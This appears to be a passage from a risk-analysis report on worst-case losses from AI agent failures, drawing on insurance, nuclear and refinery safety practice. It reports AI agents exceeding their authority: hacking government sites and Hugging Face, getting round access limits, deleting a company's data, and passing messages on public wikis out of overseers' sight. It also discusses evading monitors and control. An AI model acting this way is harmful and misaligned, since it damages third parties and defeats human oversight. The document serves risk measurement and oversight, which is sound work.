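Perrier's simulation would understate this danger because it uses a Gaussian copula, under which events become closer to independent the more extreme they are. If two components have a correlation of 0.5 and one has a result in its worst 1%, the other has about a 13% chance of doing so too. For the worst 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. But two copies of a model given the same misleading input might both fail nearly every time. Other copulas, some of which Perrier mentions, keep extreme events linked, but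 the forecaster still has to choose how strongly.

Companies could weaken the link by using different models for agents and their monitors, or by delaying updates for some agents. These measures help less if the models share training data and make similar mistakes, or if every agent depends on the same cloud service.

### An illustrative range for each sector

Each range below is for a single accidental failure over the coming year. If several copies of an agent fail for the same reason, they count as one failure. The ranges are illustrative, based on the older accidents and some invented assumptions, and are not adjusted for inflation.

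| Sector | Lower assumptions | Upper assumptions | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A trading agent loses money at Knight's rate until an enforced limit stops it after 10 minutes | The limit fails, and agents at three firms make the same error for 45 minutes | $100 million to $1.4 billion |
| Infrastructure | An agent's bad advice leaves 200,000 people without power, at a cost of $100 each | An agent dismisses alarms and the outage spreads to 5 million people, at $250 each | $20 million to $1.25 billion |
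| Operations | An agent's faulty update reaches 1% of a large supplier's customers before a staged release stops it | The same update reaches every customer, with losses like CrowdStrike's | $54 million to $5.4 billion |

The costs per person are the US estimates for 2003 divided by roughly 40 million affected Americans. The lower figure for operations assumes that losses fall in proportion to the number of customers affected, which would be wrong if the first 1% included a hospital or an airline.

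Each end of a range is a stressed loss. Treating the upper end as the worst plausible failure, at the 1% standard, also requires judging how likely agents are to cause something worse. This treatment is defensible for operations. One accident on CrowdStrike's scale in the past decade suggests a chance of very roughly 10% a year from all causes, and if agents were responsible for a tenth of the updates that can cause such accidents, their share of that chance would be about 1% a year. For infrastructure, the upper end is probably too high while agents mostly give advice, but it would be too low if utilities gave them control over a large part of a grid.

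The finance range depends more than the others on what agents are authorized to do. It assumes that no agent can approve withdrawals from a service like the one the Binance thieves reached. If an agent could, and it mistakenly approved withdrawals as fast as the thieves made them, the losses would reach about $3 billion in ten minutes, twice the upper figure in the table.

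## What insurers, evaluators and forecasters expect

Insurers price coverage for companies that use agents, safety evaluators rate the danger of particular models, and forecasters estimate the probability of future events. All three have to judge losses like these before they happen, and they often reach different answers because they are judging different kinds of loss.

### What insurers cover and exclude

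Most cyber insurance policies assume that a security event, such as a break-in, caused the loss. An agent can cause a loss without one, using access that its operator deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters article from August, reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. It appeared shortly after AI developers disclosed the break-ins that happened during tests.

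These insurers are mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI, and few are adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still pays when an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla AI, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of a credential. The PocketOS deletion nearly fits that description, since nobody attacked the company and the agent's token was valid. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" is not a cyber event, and the industry is discussing exclusions for such cases.

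*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a January 2026 form that lets US insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The form comes from ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers. The broker Willis found that over the year to January, professional liability insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI to ones that either explicitly accepted it or completely excluded it.

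*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build an AI insurance market. The word "retreat" describes liability insurance better than cyber insurance. Even in liability insurance, the existence of a form that permits an AI exclusion doesn't show how many insurers use it.

An insurer may exclude a risk only because there is too little claims history to price it, so an exclusion doesn't mean that the insurer expects a huge loss. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, but that result doesn't show how large the losses were or whether agents caused them. The large cases Rosanes describes don't involve agent failures. Criminals used deepfake video calls to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending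 them about $25 million, and the Minnesota solar company suing Google over its search results is seeking at least $110 million.

### Why simultaneous losses worry insurers more

An insurance policy normally limits how much the insurer pays one customer, so the insurer's worst case is many customers claiming at once. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that some of the exclusions under discussion concern cases where a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organizations.

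Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in a year. It will pay $10 million a year on average, whether or not the claims are linked. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $19 million in fewer than one year in 200, so the insurer needs about $9 million of capital beyond its expected claims. If all the customers use the same model and can only fail together, there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion, and it needs $990 million.

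If that capital costs 10% a year, it would add about $900 to each customer's premium in the independent case and $99,000 in the linked case, on top of $10,000 for expected claims. Few companies would pay $109,000 a year for $1 million of cover, so the insurer would probably exclude the shared failure or cap its total payout.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2018, Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR published a scenario in which a leading cloud provider went offline for three to six days. They estimated that US businesses would lose about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay at most about $3 billion. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, puts the whole cyber insurance market last year at nearly $15 billion, so the maximum payout would equal about a fifth of it. The scenario predates today's agents, but a faulty model update that reached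 many companies at once could produce a similar pattern of claims.

Insurance prices are a poor guide to the worst plausible failure of a single agent. If an agent cost a company $1 billion and the company's policy had a $50 million limit, the company and its customers would bear the other $950 million. Cyber policies also usually last a year, so an insurer can raise its price or withdraw cover at renewal and has less need to predict what agents will be able to do in 2029.

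### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

AI developers and evaluators ask a narrower question about much larger losses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the models Anthropic had in mid-July could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Roughly, Anthropic calls a model misaligned if its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

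The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that honest mistakes don't count toward the rating. Readers can therefore infer little from a low rating about accidents like the CrowdStrike outage.

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would be expected to do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then argues that the result is small:

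- Its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In tests, they did poorly at complex reasoning that they didn't write down and at disguising their actions.
- Severe misalignment that affected a model's behavior in many situations would probably have shown up in testing or in earlier models.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, and Anthropic is less confident about it. But a model would have to think at length about causing a catastrophe, and monitoring would probably catch it at least once.

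Anthropic concludes that these claims imply a very low risk, but rates the risk "low" because uncertainty has increased. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert action were wrong. That one error could affect several parts of a risk calculation at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of dangerous misalignment, that it would do $100 billion of harm, and that safeguards would miss 10% of this. The expected harm is $100 million. If models turned out to be good at hiding, the chance might be 3% and the missed share 60%, which would raise the expected harm to $1.8 billion.

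The blogger also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. During its security evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. The incident rate was about one in 47,000, so checking a small sample would probably have missed all three. This is good evidence against relying on Anthropic's monitoring as it was then, though the company may have improved it since.

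### METR's agreement and its limits

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but gave a different main reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

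METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning more thoroughly than its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they become less safe as they improve. At METR's latest doubling time, task horizons would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December. The chance of a catastrophe may not grow at the same rate, because a model might need several abilities that improve at different rates to cause one. But a rating that depends on what models can't do has to be reassessed often, and safeguards must improve to keep the risk from rising.

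Measuring how much protection remains is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

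METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Such weaknesses could spoil a long covert plan, but they could also cause an accident while the agent is doing its assigned work, so limited capability protects against deliberate harm much better than against mistakes.

METR's other findings from this year also suggest that the margin is narrow. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more confidential evidence than the October review. It agreed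 that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating AI research was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A good record so far is only limited evidence of safety. In an earlier review, METR (2026) considered the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. If each week carries the same independent risk, ten weeks without a major incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weekly chance of one as high as 26%. METR had other reasons to believe that the true figure was far lower.

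Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the whole field lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

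### The case that organizations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

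Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns.

This argument gives reason to expect that agents' authority will grow more slowly than their ability. The owners of systems where a mistake could cost billions are often the most cautious. At the large bank described earlier, analysts still approve every fraud rule the agent proposes, and security agencies advise utilities not to let language models make safety decisions. If such limits hold, a tenfold increase in task horizons could leave the worst plausible failure almost unchanged.

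The weakness of this argument is that the pace of social change depends on typical organizations, while the worst failure depends on the least cautious ones. Suppose 99 of 100 large software suppliers require a person to approve each update, and one lets an agent release updates alone. Adoption would be only 1%, but that supplier's customers could still suffer an outage on CrowdStrike's scale. Software companies also face fewer legal barriers than hospitals or banks, and OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents within months.

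Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs, so some of the delays that now limit AI's effects may not be permanent. They also favor a broad set of defenses besides alignment, and think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. Railway's offsite copy of PocketOS's data is a small example of this kind of defense, because it worked even though the agent had misbehaved and the access controls had failed.

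They believe there is a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with checkable answers. They plan to test this part of their view by repeatedly giving new agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would be evidence against a growing gap. The claim about organizations could still hold, because companies might be slow to use the better agents. It would count against that claim if hospitals, banks or utilities gave agents control soon after the agents became capable enough.

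### Forecasts of AI-caused losses

Forecasts could in principle help estimate the worst plausible failure, but the best-known ones concern far larger disasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was about 2% among people with strong forecasting records and 12% among AI specialists. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

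An accident that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would not count in either exercise. Both also predate agents that can work for hours. The second question had no deadline, so events can't prove a respondent wrong.

The insurance broker Aon has forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, a much nearer date. The forecast leaves out accidents, and an attack could count as involving AI only because a criminal used a chatbot to write an email.

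This is thin evidence for a loss forecast. A more useful question would be whether, by the end of 2027, a single accidental failure of an AI agent will cause at least $100 million in direct losses, according to a court, a regulator or a company's audited accounts. The question would need careful rules for deciding whether the AI caused a loss, because AI's role was disputed in the Kiro outage, the Swedish television deletion and the Binance theft. Without those rules, two forecasters could expect the same events and still give different probabilities.

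Asking forecasters about only one loss threshold would not be enough. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance of a loss above $100 million, but one gives a 2% chance of a loss above $1 billion and the other gives 0.1%. Under a power law, these estimates imply tail exponents of about 0.7 and 2. At the 1% standard, the worst plausible failure is then about $2.7 billion for the first forecaster and about $316 million for the second.

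### Where the judgments conflict

METR and Kapoor and colleagues could both be right about the present. Agents may be too limited to cause a catastrophe, and most organizations may be too cautious to give them enough authority to cause one. Their differences matter more for the next few years, when the worst plausible failure will depend on how quickly organizations give more capable agents more authority and whether safeguards keep up.

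If the company triples the uncapped refund agent's payment rate and detects faults three times as fast, the loss stays the same. If detection instead takes three times as long, perhaps because the agent's work is harder to check, the loss grows ninefold.

| Question | Evidence for fast-growing losses | Evidence for slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Will authority follow ability quickly? | Banks and utilities remove approval steps within months of a better model's release | They keep those steps even after agents outperform their staff in trials |
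| Will safeguards keep up? | Newer models evade monitors that caught older ones | Independent testers with full access repeatedly fail to get harmful actions past the monitors |
| Will failures stay separate? | One model update causes claims from many policyholders | Similar faults stay within single companies because of staged releases and enforced caps |

A year without a large loss would barely help to settle the matter. Suppose one side puts the annual chance of a $1 billion agent accident at 10% and the other puts it at 1%. An observer who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should still give the first a 48% chance of being right after a year without one. If such an accident happened during that year, the observer should instead give the first view a 91% chance.

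## Which measurements would give early warning

A year without a large loss is only weak evidence about the risk of one, so early warning has to come from events that happen more often than disasters. The oil and nuclear industries have used such measurements for decades. BP's experience shows that a badly chosen measurement can do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have acted.

### The injury rate at Texas City

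On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without draining any. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited.

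The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that managers had relied on the wrong measure, the refinery's injury rate. In July 2004, the refinery told a senior BP executive that this rate was its "best ever". BP's leaders considered intervening further at the site but did not because injury rates had improved. BP's formula also counted a death the same as any other injury, so the refinery's three deaths in 2004 raised the rate no more than three other injuries would have.

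Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls, which a company can reduce with stricter rules and better equipment even while its gauges and valves deteriorate. Leaks and similar losses of containment at the plant rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and BP tracked this number without managing it. The vent stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, none of which BP or the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated.

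Pay also affected the figures. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the responsible manager said the rate had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. Even the 95% may have been too high, because the CSB found that staff often ticked off requirements they had not met.

The right measurement is easier to pick after an explosion. An independent panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, so nobody could have used those problems to predict which refinery would have the disaster, or when. Still, the leaks were much closer to the cause of the explosion than the injuries were. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* notes that the industry has since developed and tracked more safety performance indicators.

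For a company using AI agents, the equivalent of the injury rate would be a count of small errors, such as mistaken refunds or failed software builds. Better models will probably reduce that count even if one of the agents holds a token that can delete the company's data.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have led to severe core damage in a reactor if more things had gone wrong.

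The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If something disturbed a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the chance that core damage would have followed, given what else failed. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

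Only nine of the 165 event reports that nuclear plants filed in 2024 met the threshold for a precursor, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). An inspection identified a tenth precursor. One of the ten was a faulty controller for a ventilation fan in an emergency generator's room, and the fault lasted 274 days.

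From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. If the next decade had three major precursors instead of two, and ten fewer minor ones, the count would fall from 74 to 65 but the total risk would rise by more than a quarter.

Companies could score their agents' near misses in a similar way. Suppose each blocked attempt to overwrite a test file had a 10% chance of succeeding and would have cost $1,000, while each blocked attempt to delete the customer database had a 5% chance and would have cost $10 million:

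| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts to overwrite a test file | 1,000 | 500 |
| Blocked attempts to delete the database | 1 | 2 |
| Total count | 1,001 | 502 |
| Loss weighted by its chance of happening | $600,000 | $1,050,000 |

The count halves while the weighted loss rises by 75%. The weighted loss is an expected value, so a company worried about its worst plausible failure should look separately at the near misses with the largest possible losses.

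The NRC's second calculation would apply to faults that no agent has yet encountered. PocketOS's token, for example, was dangerous from the day someone stored it with authority over the whole account. A company that scored such faults could have counted the token before the agent found it.

The weights would be much less reliable for agents than for reactors. The NRC has detailed models of how each plant's safeguards could fail, while the 5% in the example is a guess. An agent may also try another route after a safeguard blocks it. Even so, sorting near misses into broad bands by possible loss, such as below $10,000 and above $1 million, would be better than counting them all equally.

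Good data also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Hunter found 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the last three years, tying the program's record for any three-year period, but there was no statistically significant trend over the decade.

### What a quiet record can show

If an agent completes n independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each run has a chance p of serious failure, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a serious failure, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that went on to do 100,000 similar runs a year would have about 300 serious failures annually.

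Ruling out rare failures takes far more runs than most companies will ever have. Suppose a company does 10,000 runs a year and wants at most a 1% annual chance of any serious failure. The serious failure rate must then be below about 1 in a million runs. Showing this would take 3 million runs without a serious failure, which the company would need 300 years to complete.

The bound applies only to comparable runs. If the company raises an agent's spending limit from $500 to $50,000, a mistake that was trivial before may now be serious, so the earlier runs no longer count as evidence about serious failures. Short runs are also weaker evidence about longer tasks. If the risk per hour is constant, 1,000 one-hour runs without a serious failure are equivalent to 125 eight-hour runs, so the failure rate could still be as high as 2.4% per eight-hour run. It could be higher if agents are more likely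 to lose track of their rules late in a task. A company that replaces its model after every 1,000 runs, and can't assume that the new one behaves like the old one, can never show that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

A record can also show no failures because nobody has noticed them yet. OpenAI took 54 days to detect that one of its agents had reached an Australian government portal. With delays like that, we can't assume that the most recent two months of runs were free of failures.

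### Seven candidate indicators

A useful leading indicator should change before a large loss and track events that happen often enough to be counted. Nobody has tested the seven candidates below against a record of serious agent accidents, because too few have happened. The case for each is based on how agents fail and on what happened in smaller incidents.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data |
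|---|---|---|
| Blocked out-of-scope attempts | How often agents try to exceed their limits and fail | Developers, operators and the outside services that refuse the requests |
| Share of irreversible actions | How much of what agents do would be hard to undo | Operators and the companies whose tools carry out the actions |
| Unattended time | How long agents act between human checks | Operators and the makers of agent products |
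| Detection delay compared with time to do damage | Whether a person could step in before the damage is complete | Operators, and outsiders if the agent affected them |
| Harm to third parties | Damage to people and organizations that did not deploy the agent | Mostly those people and organizations |
| Failed recoveries | How often attempts to undo damage fail or take too long | Operators and hosting companies |
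| Authority granted per agent | What each agent's permissions allow it to change | Operators, cloud providers and banks |

Blocked out-of-scope attempts should rise early because safeguards stop many attempts for each one that takes effect, about 99 if permissions stop 99% of them. But the number of blocked attempts can fall while more attempts succeed. If agents make 1,000 out-of-scope attempts a month and a change in permissions raises the share that take effect from 1% to 20%, blocked attempts fall from 990 to 800 while successful ones rise from 10 to 200. An operator therefore needs to know both the total number of attempts per task and the share that take effect, which Bouke calls the boundary yield.

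If agents hide some of their attempts, the estimated rate of attempts will also be too low. Bouke treats this concealment as missing data. Agents may behave differently when they have more attempts, so operators would need to measure the rate again whenever they gave agents longer tasks, even if the model and its permissions stayed the same.

The share of irreversible actions should rise before losses do if operators start trusting agents with payments and deletions that people used to handle. But the share alone is misleading. If it fell from 0.8% to 0.4% while agents did ten times as much, the number of irreversible actions would rise fivefold. Most would still be minor, so a better measure is the number of irreversible actions above a stated value that agents took without a person checking them. This number would also fall when safeguards improved. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example,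 made deletions reversible without any change in the agents.

Unattended time grows as people learn to trust an agent, which can happen long before the agent makes a serious mistake. As with Claude Code, the longest runs are a better guide than typical ones. This indicator's main weakness is that a logged approval doesn't prove anyone looked. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. The high-autonomy incidents in their paper also include cases in which supervision lapsed while the system still seemed to work well.

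An operator could test its reviewers by planting harmless errors and counting how many they catch. If they caught 90% one year and 50% the next, five times as many errors would get through, even if the recorded unattended time stayed the same.

Operators can learn little from detection delay unless they also know how fast the agent can do damage. At PocketOS, cutting the delay from ten minutes to one would have saved no data, because the deletion took only seconds. Faster detection helps when damage builds up slowly, as it would from a faulty refund rule. Operators can measure the delay before a real failure by planting a harmless fault and timing how long staff take to notice it.

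Detection delays in real incidents look shorter than they are, because nobody can time a failure that is still undiscovered. Suppose ten faults begin on the same day, and staff notice five after one day and the other five after 100 days. An analyst who checked the records after a month would report an average delay of one day, when the true average is about 50 days.

Harm to third parties gives a weaker early warning because it is already a loss. It is worth tracking mainly because it can be absent from an operator's own records. Wang and colleagues found high-autonomy incidents that harmed people who had never used the agent, and such people may not know that an agent was responsible. Unwanted contact with outsiders, such as a burst of strange requests to a website, should be more common than harm and appear earlier. But ordinary bots send strange requests too, so counting these contacts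 would produce many false alarms unless developers helped identify their agents' traffic.

Failed recoveries would show that the last safeguard was weakening. Real recoveries are too rare to give a reliable rate, but an operator can practice restoring its backups every month. If operators counted only failures, they would record PocketOS as a success and overlook how much depended on the offsite copy. They should therefore record how many safeguards were left when the damage stopped, much as the NRC's analysts consider which equipment still worked.

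Authority should change first, because an operator usually has to grant a permission before an agent can misuse it. It can also be measured before any failure occurs. The average is a poor summary, though. Suppose a company has ten agents that can each spend $10,000. It raises one agent's limit to $1 million and adds 990 agents with limits of $100. The average limit falls from $10,000 to about $1,200, while the largest rises a hundredfold.

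An agent may also be able to reach more than its formal permissions suggest, as in the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face intrusion. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely gave consistent information about approval requirements or the range of actions an agent could take, so public data can't yet supply this information.

### Failed attacks on a Canadian archive

A 2026 incident provides a small test of these indicators. Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity, found signs that agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced 899 requests made on 28 May and 9 June. The requests sought records of Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911 and went through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. Thirteen of them contained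 attack code.

The attacks apparently failed. *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada's cyber security center found no indication of a breach. The tactics resemble those of agents Transluce has linked to OpenAI, but Transluce does not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

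Other signs came earlier. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues used public records from a web security service to trace similar activity back to at least March. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes a separate investigation of agents that left each other messages on public websites. Together, the accounts give this sequence:

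| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics fails with simpler methods, then packs a program into a web address to get around access limits |
| 25–26 May | Agents try to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library |
| 28 May | Agents probe Library and Archives Canada and try to break into Data USA, a public statistics site |
| 2 June | A moderator notices agents' messages on a German developer wiki and removes them as spam |
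| 9 June | Agents send more requests to the Canadian archive |
| 17 June | Agents try to break into a US Department of Education website |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 23 September | Transluce publishes its first findings |
| 28 September | Transluce tells the Canadian government about the attempts on its archive |

The first Canadian attempt came six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the Canadian government heard of it from Transluce only 123 days after it happened. The attempt on Data USA is better evidence of a missed warning, because Cable and colleagues link it to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. Neither attempt shows that the same agents later broke into Hugging Face.

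The wiki moderator saw part of the activity but had no reason to treat it as more than spam. The agents' posts on the wiki stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company may have known of a problem 17 days before the intrusion. The public had no account of the wider pattern until September.

Once investigators knew what to look for, they quickly found more incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics startup Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 organizations' websites between March and September. The firm made this finding within days of starting its investigation. Most of the data was public. A count of third-party incidents can therefore mislead, because it depends on when people searched as well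 as when agents acted.

Of the seven indicators, out-of-scope attempts would have given the clearest warning. The share of irreversible actions would have given none, because looking up old records doesn't change anything. There was no known damage to recover from, and the agents' authority would have looked modest, since their task seemed to require only reading web pages. The public traces don't show how long the agents ran between human checks. Detection delay was very long, but nobody could calculate it until the attempts were detected.

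The attempted attacks would have been a useful signal only if they were divided by the right number. Attack code appeared in 1.4% of the requests to the Canadian archive. Cable and colleagues identified one clear attack among more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. But the agents there seem to have been answering a single benchmark question about school counselors and bullying, and they still resorted to hacking. Counting attempts per task would have shown this much better than counting them per request.

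A score based only on the immediate stakes would also have missed the danger. A successful attack might have exposed some century-old divorce records, many of which were already open to the public. But agents with an ordinary research task had tried to hack a website when simpler methods failed, and copies of the same model may do the same where the stakes are higher. A near miss therefore needs two scores, one for the immediate damage it could have done and one for the damage the same behavior could do with the most powerful permissions that any copy holds.

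The second score would produce more false alarms. The two Transluce reports describe attempts on five organizations' websites. None appears to have succeeded, though the records the researchers examined are incomplete. One serious intrusion followed, and nobody knows how many similar attempts were not followed by one. An operator could respond to a high score with a small step, such as reading the logs of similar runs, and pause the agents only if it found more attempts.

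### What companies have to report

Current laws mostly require reports after serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Makers of high-risk systems must report within 2 to 15 days. High-risk systems include some AI used in hiring and critical infrastructure, but usually not coding or refund agents.

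California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that destroyed $100 million of company data without injuring anyone would probably fall below these thresholds.

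One part of SB 53 comes closer to early warning: a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm follows. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers similar incidents and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

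Probably none of these laws would have required a report on the attempts on the Canadian archive, even if the developer had known about them immediately. The attempts caused no known harm, and there is no public evidence that the agents deceived their developer.

According to Bouke, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest of the 2026 incidents as an early warning of loss of human control, and called for broader incident reporting like that used in aviation and medicine. Aviation schemes collect near misses as well as accidents, so a similar scheme for AI could have included the Canadian attempts. It would work best if outsiders could contribute, because a scheme open only to AI companies would have excluded the wiki moderator who noticed the agents in early June.

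Since voluntary reports can't give reliable rates, the nuclear program is a better model for a leading indicator. Plants must report certain events, and analysts score them by a common method. AI agents would produce too many blocked attempts to analyze by hand, so software could count the minor ones while people examine those with the largest possible losses.

Even compulsory reporting of near misses would leave several of the seven indicators unmeasured. It could provide data on blocked attempts, detection delays, failed recoveries and some harm to third parties. But unattended time, the share of irreversible actions and the authority granted to each agent describe ordinary use, so developers and operators would have to publish those figures regularly, whether or not there had been an incident. The three laws impose no general duty to do so. They also place most of their reporting duties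 on developers, although the companies that deploy agents hold much of the information about permissions and backups.
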